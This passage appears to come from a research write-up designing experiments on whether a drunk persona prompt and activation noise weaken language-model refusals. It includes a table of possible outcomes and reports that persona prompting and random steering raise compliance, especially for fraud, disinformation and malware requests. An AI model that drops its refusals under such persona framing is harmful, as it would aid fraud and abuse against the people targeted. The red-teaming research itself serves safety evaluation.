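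| Typing errors alone work as well as a drunk persona that makes them | Style |
| Neutral text of the same length works as well as the drunk persona | General sensitivity to the prompt |
| The judge reports more harmful replies, but people don't | Judge error |
| Refusals of harmful requests and of their harmless twins fall together, and the model still tells them apart | Greater readiness to say yes, which could have either cause |
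| A model told it is altered behaves like one told to pretend | Nothing about belief, since it may be performing |
| The persona and the noise both raise compliance, and the interaction is near zero | Nothing about how the persona works |
| The interaction is positive in points and negative in log odds | Nothing about whether the two reinforce each other |
| Noise has no effect on compliance and changes few replies | Nothing, because the dose may be too low |
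| Nearly all requests get refusals, or nearly all get harmful answers, in every cell | Nothing |

The kinds of harm involved may be less informative than the script theory suggests. Shetty and colleagues found that inducing drunk language was particularly effective for disinformation, fraud and malware. Random steering of Llama-3.1-8B also had its largest effect on fraud, with 13% compliance compared with 4.6% overall. A drunk persona's help with fraud could therefore reflect what the model has learned about drunk people, or just its weak refusals of fraud.

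Any pattern should also appear in a second model and a repeat run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports surprisingly large variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to a model's fine-tuning setup.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

Outside researchers can't add noise to a model's activations if they can access it only through a website or API, but they can still run the unperturbed half of the experiment, with the drunk and sober personas and all the control prompts. What such models are told about their situation can affect their responses. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), describing a tool as relieving strain changed what Gemini and Grok reported about themselves, even when the researchers told them to ignore that description.

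This half can test the style explanation and whether the role's reputation matters, but it doesn't show what real damage would look like in the same model. Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for noise. Outsiders may also lack access to next-token probabilities, which Yang and colleagues found much more sensitive than counting changed answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that companies often update or withdraw models without notice, and that submitting harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions.

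The companies could run all four cells on their own models. Until they do, outsiders can run the two unperturbed cells on both a closed model and an open one. If all the prompts have similar effects in the two models, the closed model is somewhat more likely to respond to noise as the open one does, but only an experiment on the closed model could confirm this.
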